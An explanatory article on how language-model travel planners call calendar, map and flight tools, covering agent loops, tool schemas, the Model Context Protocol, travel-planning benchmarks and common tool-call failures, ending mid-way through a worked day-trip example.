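# How language-model planners use calendars, maps and flight data

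## What a planner with tools does and what counts as a correct plan

A language-model planner is a program that turns a request in ordinary words into an itinerary or a schedule. It is built around a large language model, which generates text based on patterns in its training data. Developers connect the model to outside services such as a calendar, a map service, a flight search or a hotel database, because a usable plan depends on facts missing from the training data. Researchers often test these planners on travel. A trip combines transport, lodging, meals and dates, and changing one tends to affect the others.

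Suppose a user in Sarasota, Florida, asks for a three-day trip to Chicago, from Monday 22 to Wednesday 24 March 2027, for at most $1,900 total. She has a meeting downtown at 2 p.m. on Monday. A model can learn from training that Chicago is far enough away for a three-day trip to call for a flight, and that its clocks run an hour behind Sarasota's. The model has to look up which flights leave that morning, their fares and remaining seats, which hotels have vacant rooms, how long the ride from the airport takes at midday on a Monday, which museums are open on Tuesday, and what else is in the user's calendar.

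A model without lookups can still fill each of these places, often in a plausible format. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of such planners, includes a case in which an agent repeatedly searched for flights in the wrong year, found none, and then added flight number F1234567 to the itinerary. Researchers call the opposite practice grounding, in which every fact in a plan comes from a lookup and none from the model's memory.

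### The agent loop

A tool is an outside program or service, such as a flight search, that a language model can use by generating a request. This request, known as a tool call, is structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. The tool result is the data that comes back, which is added to the model's input. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, also uses the terms function, function call and function call output, respectively.

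For the Chicago trip, a first call might look like this (the flights are invented):

```
{"tool": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"from": "SRQ", "to": "ORD", "date": "2027-03-22"}}
```

And the reply:

```
{"flights": [
  {"id": "A", "departs": "07:40", "arrives": "09:35", "price_usd": 212},
  {"id": "B", "departs": "12:25", "arrives": "14:20", "price_usd": 148}]}
```

Flight B costs 64 dollars less and lands twenty minutes after the meeting begins.

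The model itself executes nothing. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, the arrangement is a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, the model outputs a request, and the developer's own code usually does the work. (Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, themselves.) The exchange goes round in a loop:

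1. The application sends the model the user's request together with a description of each tool.
2. The model returns either an answer or one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs the calls.
4. The application sends the whole conversation again, with the calls and their results at the end.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns an answer and no further call.

A language model that runs in this loop is an agent. Nothing in the loop guarantees that it ends, so developers commonly add a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds, as Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises. The model receives only a tool's description and results, so a vague description of the date argument can lead to a search for the wrong day. Results also accumulate, so if a search returns two hundred flights, all two hundred stay in the model's input for every later round.

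### Interpreting, retrieving and choosing

Planning with tools involves three different jobs, and a planner can do one well and another badly.

Interpretation turns the user's sentences into definite requirements. Each request in the TravelPlanner data exists in two forms. The researchers first composed a structured record with fields such as origin, destination, dates, number of people, budget and room rules, then had GPT-4 write a natural request from it. One record has "pets" in the field for room rules, and the matching request mentions that the group is bringing its pets. A planner must do the reverse and infer from the mention of pets that the rooms have to allow them. Some requests omit details that the planner cannot infer from the text. The Chicago user, for example, has not mentioned whether the 1,900 dollars must cover meals. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne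 and colleagues, 2026) assigns interpretation to a separate module, which adds food preferences and travel style from a stored profile and asks the user for any essential detail that is missing.

Retrieval, the gathering of facts, is hard partly because the lookups must happen in the right order, since some depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a planner can't look up the ride from the hotel to the meeting until it knows which hotel the user will stay in. In the system of Nimasha and colleagues, one agent checks the user's calendar for the chosen dates, and the chatbot asks for other dates if there is a clash. Another agent confirms a flight before it searches for restaurants, and looks for a taxi if it finds no flights.

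The planner then has to choose a combination that fits. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) isolates this job by putting the outputs of tools such as Google Flights and Google Maps directly into the request, so that the model has nothing to look up. In one sample problem, a traveller has 14 days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. The only direct flights are between London and Bucharest and between London and Reykjavik. The stays add up to 16 days, which fit into 14 only if each of the two flight days counts for both cities. London has to come in the middle because no direct flight joins the other two cities, and Bucharest has to come last because of the meeting. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

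The distinction matters when a plan goes wrong. If the planner misreads the budget, it can do everything else correctly and still plan a trip the user didn't request. If it skips a lookup, it may invent the missing details, such as a hotel. It can also choose badly when all its facts are true, as when it books flight B because it is cheaper.

### Who does which job

Four arrangements recur in the research.

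| Arrangement | Interprets the request | Supplies the facts | Chooses the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from memory | Model | Model's training data | Model |
| Retrieving, then planning | Model | Tools, in a first phase | Model, once the facts are in |
| Alternating | Model | Tools, between steps of reasoning | Model, a piece at a time |
| Planning with a solver | Model | Tools or a database | A conventional search program |

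Planning from memory needs no tool calls and suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as which parts of a city have the most galleries. But a planner relying on memory alone has no source for the fares and vacancies of a real trip.

Retrieving all the data before planning makes a system easy to build and inspect, but anything the retrieval phase missed is unavailable during planning. If the hotels it found leave too little money for the flights, a strict version of this design can't go back and search for cheaper hotels.

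*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the alternating pattern that most later agents follow. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the resulting observation, and starts again. At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of observations and actions so far, and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each next action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$ is a thought, such as "flight B lands too late, so look at the morning flights". It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences what comes next. Yao and colleagues found that, compared with reasoning from memory alone, the lookups reduced invented facts, but the fixed alternation made the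 reasoning less flexible, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

When a planner uses a solver, the model mainly translates the request into a formal language such as PDDL, a notation for planning problems. The solver, a conventional program, then searches for a plan that meets the formal conditions.

Actual systems mix these approaches. The agents in TravelPlanner's main test alternate between reasoning and tool calls, as in ReAct, while they gather information. They save what they need to a notebook and then write the plan from it. Developers also have to decide whether code or the model sets the order of the steps. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if its path is set in code and an agent if the model directs its own tool use. A workflow is more predictable, but an agent can cope when nobody knows in advance how many lookups a trip will take. An agent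 also costs more to run, and one error is more likely to lead to others.

### What a plan has to satisfy

TravelPlanner is the most convenient source for a definition of "correct", because later work has kept its vocabulary. Xie and colleagues wrote 1,225 requests for trips within the United States: 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Trips of 3, 5 and 7 days cover one, two and three cities respectively. For 5- and 7-day trips, the user names only a state and the agent picks the cities. Easy requests are for one traveller with a budget. Medium requests are for a group of two to eight and add one further requirement, and hard ones add three.

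The agent has six search tools over a database of nearly four million records. Flights account for 3,827,361 of them, about 99%. The rest are 17,603 driving connections, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions, 5,064 places to stay and 312 cities.

Xie and colleagues distinguish three types of constraint. A hard constraint is a requirement that the user states and a program can check, such as a budget. A commonsense constraint is one that nobody states but any usable plan must meet, such as not being in two cities at once. An environment constraint is a limit that the planner can find only through a lookup, such as a sold-out flight.

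| Type | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Unavailable transport | The search finds no flight or drive between two cities |
| Environment | Unavailable attractions | The search finds no attractions in a city |
| Commonsense | Within sandbox | Every item in the plan exists in the database |
| Commonsense | Complete information | No gaps, such as a night without lodging |
| Commonsense | Within current city | Each day's activities are in that day's city |
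| Commonsense | Reasonable city route | The changes of city make sense |
| Commonsense | Diverse restaurants | No restaurant appears twice |
| Commonsense | Diverse attractions | No attraction appears twice |
| Commonsense | Non-conflicting transport | No mixing of, say, flights and the traveller's own car |
| Commonsense | Minimum nights | The stay is as long as the lodging requires |
| Hard | Budget | The total cost stays within the limit |
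| Hard | Room rule | The lodging allows pets, children, smoking and so on, as needed |
| Hard | Room type | For example, an entire home or a private room |
| Hard | Cuisine | The meals include the cuisines the user named |
| Hard | Transport | No flights, or no self-driving |

Only the eight commonsense and five hard constraints are scored. Environment constraints affect the score indirectly, because an agent that finds no flight fails the "within sandbox" constraint if it invents one and the "complete information" constraint if it leaves the journey blank.

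Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the commonsense rules reflect their own consensus. A plan that returns to Monday's breakfast café on Tuesday would break one of them, even if the traveller wanted to go back. None of the five hard constraints covers a fixed appointment like the Chicago meeting, though NATURAL PLAN does include such appointments.

The two benchmarks also use different tests for a correct plan. Zheng and colleagues added constraints to their trip and calendar problems until only one solution remained, and they compare the model's answer with it. A TravelPlanner request can have many correct plans. Twenty graduate students worked out a feasible plan for every request, so each has at least one. The researchers then reset each budget based on that plan's cost, so that generous limits wouldn't make the task easy. To score a new plan, GPT-4-Turbo extracts its flights, meals and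 lodging into a fixed format, and scripts then test each constraint.

TravelPlanner has two modes. In two-stage mode, the agent must gather information before it plans. In sole-planning mode, the researchers supply the information and the model only has to plan. The difference between an agent's scores in the two modes approximates how much having to gather information lowers its score. It is not an exact measure because sole-planning mode also removes a planning decision by fixing the destination cities in advance, using those in the human plans.

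### From single constraints to whole plans

The simplest measure is the delivery rate, the share of requests for which the agent produces a plan at all within 30 steps. For the constraints, let $P$ be the set of plans under test and $C_p$ the set of constraints that apply to plan $p$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The micro pass rate counts individual checks:

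$$\text{Micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The macro pass rate counts plans, and a plan counts only if it meets every constraint in the set:

$$\text{Macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

Xie and colleagues compute both rates once for the commonsense constraints and once for the hard ones. The final pass rate joins the two groups:

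$$\text{Final} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ is complete and meets all its commonsense and hard constraints}]}{|P|}$$

If ten plans have eight constraints each and eight of the 80 checks fail, the micro rate is 90%. If all eight failures are in one plan, the other nine pass every check and the macro rate is also 90%. If the failures are spread across eight plans, only two plans pass every check and the macro rate is 20%. The micro rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many travellers would receive a usable plan.

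The final rate suffers most, since it requires everything at once. Suppose a planner meets each of the 13 constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is

$$0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$$

so about half its plans fail somewhere. Most requests carry fewer than 13 constraints. An easy one has the eight commonsense rules and a budget, nine in all, and the same planner would pass about 63% of those. Turned round, the sum is just as severe: a final rate of 90% on 13 independent constraints demands about 99.2% on each.

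Real constraints depend on each other, so the share of fully correct plans can be higher or lower than it would be if they were independent. If a planner meets each constraint in 95% of plans and its failures always coincide, 95% of its plans are fully correct. If no two failures ever occur in the same plan, 13 constraints that each fail 5% of the time spoil 65% of plans, leaving 35% correct. Travel plans show both patterns. A missing hotel leaves a gap in the plan and also makes the total cost impossible to verify, but switching to a cheaper hotel can fix the budget and break the rule on pets.

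The OSU NLP Group explains on the benchmark's project page that the scoring leaves out plans with invented or missing details when it calculates results for individual hard constraints, because a script cannot look up the price or house rules of a hotel that does not exist.

The final pass rate is also crude, because a plan one dollar over budget fails just as one a thousand dollars over does, and a dull trip passes if it breaks no rule. Nimasha and colleagues report the same rates, but their planner uses a graded score, which falls as the budget overrun grows, to decide whether a draft needs more work.

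### Sandbox and live service

TravelPlanner runs in a sandbox, a fixed offline database that agents query with tools, so every agent gets the same facts. The flights come from a real record of March 2022, but Xie and colleagues generated each fare by multiplying the distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. They also assigned restaurants and lodgings to cities at random. In one of their reference plans, a party of five touring Colorado spends two nights in Grand Junction at a place called "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side". These random changes don't harm the test and even help it, because a model can't answer from memory. But they also mean that a high score shows only that a plan is consistent with the database and the rules, not that the trip would be pleasant or even geographically sensible within a city.

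Answers from a live service, by contrast, expire. Duffel, a company whose software lets other programs search for and book flights, says on its help page *What happens when an offer expires* that a flight offer usually lasts around half an hour, after which an attempt to book it returns an error. In *Why should I refresh offers during the search and book flow*, Duffel also tells developers to fetch the chosen offer again before asking for passenger details, since the seats may have gone or the price may have risen. A plan that met the budget when it was made can therefore exceed it an hour later, even if the planner made no mistake.

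Interfaces change as well as prices, which is why most tests of tool use rely on simulated services, according to *LiveMCPBench* (2025). Some researchers have tried a compromise between live and simulated services. In *StableToolBench* (2024), a server first looks for a stored reply to the same call, then tries the real service if there is none, and has a language model imitate the service if the real one is down. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) describes a sandbox of ten travel tools that replays stored results from real calls. Stored replies keep the facts realistic and the test repeatable, but the fares in them never change while the agent is planning.

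Some constraints that can be checked in a sandbox are hard to check against live data. *ATLAS* (2025) ran TravelPlanner requests against live search and had to drop the constraints on room type and room rules because ordinary search rarely returns that information. With live search, the search agent can also invent results, which the sandbox prevents. A plan can then match every reported result and still include a hotel that does not exist.

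## Calling the calendar, map and flight services

A model chooses its calls based on the tools' written descriptions, so each description has to include the tool's name, purpose, arguments and their types, and the fields it returns. The developer also has to decide what text the model receives when a call fails.

### Three tool schemas

Developers usually write these descriptions in JSON Schema, a notation for specifying the fields a piece of data may have and the type each must be. The three definitions below are invented, like the flights, and would cover the calendar, rides and flights for the Chicago trip.

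```json
{
  "name": "check_calendar",
  "description": "Read the user's calendar for up to 14 days. Returns events and the free gaps between them. Cannot create or move events.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start_date": {"type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "end_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Last day, inclusive, YYYY-MM-DD"}
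    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "events": {"type": "array", "description": "start, end and address of each event"},
      "free": {"type": "array", "description": "start and end of each gap"}
    },
    "required": ["events", "free"]
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "name": "get_travel_time",
  "description": "Estimate a ride or walk within one metropolitan area, including to its airports.",
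  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_place": {"type": "string", "description": "Street address or airport code"},
      "to_place": {"type": "string", "description": "Street address or airport code"},
      "depart_at": {"type": "string", "description": "With UTC offset, e.g. 2027-03-22T10:15:00-05:00"},
      "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["car", "transit", "walk"]}
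    },
    "required": ["from_place", "to_place", "depart_at", "mode"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "minutes_typical": {"type": "integer"},
      "minutes_slow": {"type": "integer", "description": "In heavy traffic or with delays"},
      "cost_usd": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["minutes_typical", "minutes_slow", "cost_usd"]
  }
}
```

```json
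{
  "name": "search_flights",
  "description": "Find one-way flights with seats on sale, cheapest first. Call once per direction. Does not book.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code, e.g. SRQ"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code, e.g. ORD"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Departure date, YYYY-MM-DD, today or later"},
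      "depart_after": {"type": "string", "description": "Optional, HH:MM at the departure airport"},
      "arrive_by": {"type": "string", "description": "Optional, HH:MM at the arrival airport"},
      "limit": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20, "default": 5}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "flights": {"type": "array", "description": "id, departs, arrives (local times), price_usd"},
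      "total_matches": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["flights", "total_matches"]
  }
}
```

Most of the details guard against specific mistakes. Sarasota and Chicago are in different time zones, so the ride lookup takes a time with a UTC offset, while the flight search uses local times, as a ticket does. The `mode` field accepts only three values, so a call with "taxi" fails immediately. Without the words "one-way" and "does not book", a model might mistake the price for a return fare or report that it had reserved a seat.

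Small choices in tool design change how many calls a plan takes. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides nine travel tools that query an offline database of Chinese cities. Its flight search resembles the one above, with an origin, a destination, a date and an optional cabin class. But its road-route tool accepts only coordinates, so an agent that knows two place names may have to look up both before requesting the route, making three calls for one ride. Zhang and colleagues describe this chain as easy to overlook. The route tool also has no departure-time argument, so it cannot distinguish a ride at rush hour from one at midnight.

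Coordinates are also easy to mix up. In the same database, the road table stores latitude first, while one field of the restaurant table stores longitude first. A model that copied Chicago's coordinates in the wrong order would place the meeting in Antarctica.

### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Every calendar, map and airline service has its own programming interface, so without a shared standard, every AI application would need a separate connector for each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to such services. A program called a server, on the service's side, exchanges messages in a fixed format with a client inside the AI application.

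Two of those messages matter most for planning. The client sends `tools/list` to get the definitions and `tools/call` to run a tool. Here is a call with last year's date, without the version and client details that a real request also carries:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"from": "SRQ", "to": "ORD", "date": "2026-03-22"}}}
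```

The server's reply:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": true,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "date 2026-03-22 is in the past. Today is 2027-02-15. Use a date from today on, e.g. 2027-03-22."}]}}
```

The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was unusable, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error, like the one above, means that the request arrived but the service could not fulfil it. Clients should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct them, but need not pass on protocol errors. The original version, Model Context Protocol (2024), listed invalid arguments as protocol errors. The current version lists a badly formatted date as an execution error, so the model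 is more likely to see it.

The 2024 version also had no output schema. A developer can now add one, and the server's structured results must match it, so the application can catch a missing price before the model receives the result. The definition still has no field for error messages, so the model usually receives them only after a call fails, unless the developer mentions the likely ones in the description.

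The July 2026 release made each request independent of earlier ones. A server that needs to keep information between requests, such as a half-finished booking, returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the release, reports that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. The release also lets a server respond to a call by requesting missing input. If a flight search lacks a passenger count, for example, the application could ask the user for it and repeat the call with the answer.

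MCP leaves the content of the schemas open. Two airlines' servers may use different names for the same field, such as `from` and `origin`, and may differ on whether quoted fares include tax. The protocol lets the same client reach both servers, but the model still has to reconcile their answers.

### Choosing what each tool does

An airline's interface might offer separate functions for routes, timetables, fares and seats. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends building a few tools around whole tasks, and describes making a separate tool for each function as a common error. For example, a developer could provide one tool that finds a free time and schedules the meeting, instead of separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. With fewer calls, the model has fewer chances to pass on a wrong value, and the intermediate results never enter its input.

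However, if a broad tool finds a slot and books it in one call, the agent cannot compare that slot with the flights first. The three schemas above therefore combine lookups (the calendar tool returns events and gaps together) but leave every booking to a separate tool.

A flight service can return every flight and let the model choose, or it can filter them itself and return only those that meet the conditions. Each flight record in the DeepPlanning database has 20 fields, including the aircraft's manufacturer. Two hundred records would put 4,000 values into the model's input, while five flights with four fields each would put in 20. The service also compares times and prices exactly, whereas a model reading a long list can miss a row or mix up two rows.

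But a strict filter can hide a good option. If the user wants to land by 9:30, a search with `arrive_by` set to 09:30 omits flight A, which lands at 9:35. It is safer to have the service filter only on fixed limits, such as the date, and leave preferences to the model, which can weigh five minutes against 64 dollars if it sees both flights.

A search tool needs a default limit on the number of results and should also report the total number of matches. If `limit` is 5 and `total_matches` is 37, the response shows that 32 flights were left out. Without the total, a model may treat the five flights as the only ones available. Anthropic caps tool responses in Claude Code, its programming agent, at 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by default. It advises developers to add instructions to a shortened result, such as a suggestion to run several narrow searches.

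The length of each result also matters. In one of Anthropic's examples, a detailed reply from a messaging tool takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72, but the concise reply leaves out identifiers that a later call may need. Flight results have to keep the `id`, because the agent cannot book without it.

An error message should include the information the model needs to correct its call. "Error 400: invalid request" doesn't indicate what to change. MCP's own sample error is much better: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." It gives the rule and the current date, which the model may not otherwise have. Its one weakness is the date format, because 08/09/2025 could mean 9 August or 8 September.

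### Which calls have to wait

A developer can draw the order of the lookups as a dependency graph, with one node for each call and an arrow from call $u$ to call $v$ if $v$ needs something that $u$ returns. For the Chicago trip, a minimal version has five calls:

```
                     +--> outbound flight (Mon) --> ride from O'Hare to the meeting
check the calendar --|
                     +--> return flight (Wed) ----> ride from downtown to O'Hare
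```

The planner calls the calendar first because the flight searches depend on when the user is free to leave on Monday and when her last appointment ends on Wednesday. It looks up the rides last because traffic depends on the time of day, which depends on the flight. The two flight searches do not affect each other, so they can run together, and so can the two ride lookups.

The total wait can't be shorter than the longest path through the graph, however many calls run at once. If the calendar and ride calls take one second each and each flight search takes four, running the five calls one after another takes $1+4+4+1+1 = 11$ seconds. Running the independent calls in parallel cuts the wait to $1+4+1 = 6$ seconds.

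An agent can remove dependencies between calls by guessing. It could start both flight searches while the calendar lookup is still running, then discard the flights that clash with an appointment. That saves a second here, but the searches are wasted if the user is busy all morning.

In this example, the ride time depends on when the flight arrives, but the latest acceptable arrival also depends on the ride time. The graph avoids a circle only if the planner starts with an assumption, such as two hours between landing and the meeting, and checks it once it has the actual ride time. Discarding a ticket costs money, unlike discarding a search result, so the planner should wait for all the lookups to come back before buying anything.

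### Reasoning between calls, or planning them in advance

The graph determines which calls must wait, but not when the model reasons. Suppose each request to the model counts as one round.

**ReAct** has a round for every call. The model asks for the calendar, reads it, asks for Monday's flights, reads them, and continues in this way until it has both rides. Five calls take five rounds, and the answer takes a sixth. Because the model reads each result before choosing the next call, it can react to surprises. The price is repeated reading. If the instructions, schemas and request come to $p$ tokens and each call with its result adds $r$, then $n$ calls require the model to read

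$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}(p + kr) = (n+1)\,p + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,r$$

tokens in all. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Model providers can store and reuse the processing of text that has not changed, which makes the repetition cheaper. This is one reason why MCP now recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time.

With **bundled calls**, the model follows the same loop but requests both flight searches in one reply and both rides in another. The five calls then take three rounds, plus one for the answer.

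**ReWOO**, short for "reasoning without observation", separates the planning from the lookups entirely. Binfeng Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In the first round, a planner writes out every call in advance and uses placeholders for results that do not exist yet:

```
#E1 = check_calendar(2027-03-22 to 2027-03-24)
#E2 = search_flights(SRQ to ORD, Monday, times from #E1, limit 1)
#E3 = search_flights(ORD to SRQ, Wednesday, times from #E1, limit 1)
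#E4 = get_travel_time(ORD to the meeting, at arrival of #E2)
#E5 = get_travel_time(downtown to ORD, before departure of #E3)
```

Workers then run the calls and fill in the placeholders. In the second round, a language model that Xu and colleagues call the solver reads all the evidence and writes the answer. Two rounds are enough only if code can extract the right value from each result, which is why the search is limited to one flight. If it returned five, choosing one before the ride lookup would usually require another request to a model.

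**LLMCompiler**, which Sehoon Kim and colleagues also published in 2023, adds parallel execution. Its planner writes the calls and their dependencies, and a task-fetching unit sends each call to be run as soon as the results it needs are available. The two flight searches therefore start together, and each ride lookup starts when its own flight is known. At the end, a model either answers or triggers a new plan.

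The table compares the four on the Chicago example, with $p = 2{,}000$ and $r = 800$. The token figures come from the formulas, not from measurements.

| Scheme | Tool calls | Model rounds | Successive waits for tools | Tokens read by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one call at a time | 5 | 6 | 5 | 24,000 |
| ReAct with bundled calls | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15,200 |
| ReWOO, calls run in order | 5 | 2 | 5 | about 8,000 |
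| LLMCompiler | 5 | 2 | 3 | about 8,000 |

The comparison changes if the first search for a return flight finds nothing and the planner has to try again with an earlier departure. ReAct makes one more call, for a total of six calls and seven rounds. With bundled calls, the second search runs alongside the first ride lookup, and the total is five rounds. LLMCompiler needs a second plan and a second closing round, for a total of four rounds, so its lead over bundled calls shrinks from two rounds to one. Basic ReWOO has no step for revising its plan, so it finishes after two rounds without a return flight.

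Plan-first schemes therefore suit requests with predictable lookups, such as the same weekly trip to the same office. A loop that reads each result is better suited to searching when many flights are sold out. Zhang and colleagues observed both styles in ordinary tool-calling models. GPT-5.1 tended to bundle many calls into one turn, while GPT-5.2 worked step by step. GPT-5.2 scored 12.7% higher on the travel tasks but took nearly ten times as many turns. Because these are different models, it is unclear how much of the higher score came from working step by step.

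### How calls fail

A tool call can be wrong in form or in substance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, lists seven error types from an earlier benchmark called ToolScan: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, repeated calls, invented function names and badly formatted output. A program that checks calls against a schema can catch wrong argument names and types, invented function names and bad formatting, but repeated calls, missing calls and most wrong values can pass.

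In the 2024 TravelPlanner test, Xie and colleagues attributed 37.3% of the tool-use errors made by GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, to invalid actions and 6.0% to loops of repeated actions. Agents kept repeating actions even after feedback that those actions were invalid or had found nothing. The test ended a run after three consecutive failed attempts or a repetitive loop.

The searches in the wrong year belong to this group. Every such call was valid but returned nothing, because the flight data covered only 1 March to 1 April 2022. The tool's description did not mention that range, and its example was a search for 1 October 2022, a date outside it. Another description explained the argument "State" as the name of a city. Nobody has measured how much these mistakes contributed, but they are easy to fix. In a related case, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to web search queries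 until Anthropic improved the search tool's description.

The planners skipped many lookups. For a seven-day trip, the reference solutions needed four flight searches and four driving lookups, but GPT-4-Turbo saved an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving lookups to its notebook. A missing call produces no error message, so a developer who reads only the errors will not notice it. Zhang and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 also skipped travel times between places, more often as the number of attractions grew.

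*LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, August 2026), a more recent benchmark, looks closely at calls that are valid but poorly chosen. It gives agents a database covering about 10 square kilometres of a city, with more than 3,600 places and some 200,000 posts and comments from the Chinese social network RedNote. Agents use an MCP server to search for places and posts, open the details of one, find what is nearby and calculate a route. In one of the 667 requests, a user in Wuhan is driving to meet a friend and wants to stop on the way to play with short-legged dogs and to see a popular sunset spot by the lake. Each request has a single correct answer, and each agent may make at most 30 tool calls.

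Dong and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at three levels of difficulty. A plan passes if it gets every measurable detail right and a panel of three language models scores it above 0.9 on the requirements that code cannot check. Tool efficiency is the number of calls in the reference solution divided by the number the agent made, capped at 100%.

| Level | What the request needs | Tool efficiency | Pass rate |
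|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | One lookup | 76.2% | 89.4% |
| L1 | Several lookups and a calculation | 53.7% | 57.7% |
| L2 | Lookups combined with unstated constraints and preferences | 44.6% | 40.2% |

The 40.2% overstates how well the agents plan trips, because it includes questions about single places, and the best model passed 94.3% of those even at L2. On trip design at L2, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 28.6%, and the ten models averaged about 17%.

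Dong and colleagues sort the failed calls into three classes: parameter errors, results cut off because the query was too broad, and empty results or errors because the conditions were imprecise. Most failed calls came back limited or empty, and only a small fraction had a wrong format or type. In the request about dogs, for example, the database has a tag for corgis but not for short-legged dogs, so the agent must work out which word the map uses. In one failed run, an agent chose a wrong tag and kept retrieving irrelevant places until it had used all 30 calls. Yao and colleagues found an early form of the same weakness in ReAct, where searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures they examined on Wikipedia questions.

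Part of LifePlanner's difficulty comes from its tools, which the researchers made sparse on purpose. A place search returns no opening hours, so the agent must open each candidate separately. The route tool handles one leg at a time. To compare every order of $k$ stops between a fixed start and end, an agent that looks up each direction separately needs $k(k+1)$ routes, so five stops would use up the budget of 30. The researchers gave richer tools to the program that generated the test questions. Its searches return full records, and it can compare all the orders in one call. The pass rates therefore apply to these models with these tools, and a developer who can design better tools should expect fewer wasted calls.

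Each kind of failure leaves a different trace in the log of calls and results.

| Failure | Symptom in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad parameter | An error directly after the call | Fixed lists of values and format examples in the schema; an error that contains a valid alternative |
| Invented parameter | A value found in neither the request nor any earlier result | A server that asks the user for the missing value |
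| Result cut off | As many results as the limit allows, with a larger total | A narrower query; a total in every result |
| Empty result | A valid call and an empty list | The nearest match in the reply ("none by 09:30; the earliest lands at 09:35"); a list of valid tags |
| Wrong year | Several empty results in a row, all for the same wrong year | Today's date in the instructions; an error for dates outside the data |
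| Repeated call | The same tool and arguments twice, with nothing changed in between | Code that blocks the duplicate and points to the earlier result |
| Missing lookup | No error, but a fare or ride in the plan that matches no result | A check of every item against the log; one tool that returns the commonly forgotten fact with the rest |

Invented parameters are the easiest errors to miss because the call still succeeds. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to make up a plausible value when the user left out a required one. If the Chicago user had not named her departure airport, a model might choose Tampa, an hour's drive north, and return real flights and prices from the wrong city. Making the parameter required does not help, since the model can fill it with a guess. Either the application has to check where the value came from, or the agent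 has to ask the user for it.

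## Combining the answers into one schedule

Even when a planner has looked up every flight, ride time and calendar entry correctly, many combinations of them still fail. For example, an expensive evening flight may leave too little money for a morning taxi. The invented day trip below is small enough to solve by hand.

### A day trip with one solution

A traveller works in city A and has a client in city B, which is one hour ahead. A call at her office ends at 10:00. Her calendar shows everything in A's time and lists the client meeting as 14:30 to 16:30, which is 15:30 to 17:30 in B. She must be home by 21:00 and has $425 to spend. The flight search returned six flights, with departure and arrival times given in each airport's local time.

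| Flight | Departs | Lands | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out 1 | 11:15 in A | 13:30 in B | $95 |
| Out 2 | 12:00 in A | 14:15 in B | $180 |
| Out 3 | 13:00 in A | 15:15 in B | $120 |
| Back 1 | 18:45 in B | 19:00 in A | $90 |
| Back 2 | 19:30 in B | 19:45 in A | $170 |
| Back 3 | 21:00 in B | 21:15 in A | $80 |

The map service returned the rides.

| Ride | Taxi | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Office to airport A | 45 minutes, $25 | 60 minutes, $5 |
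| Airport B to the client, or back | 40 minutes, $20 | None |
| Airport A to home | 35 minutes, $25 | 60 minutes, $5 |

The planner allows 60 minutes at the airport before a departure and 20 minutes after a landing. Three flights out, three flights back, and a choice of taxi or train at both the start and end of the day in A give $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 36$ combinations.

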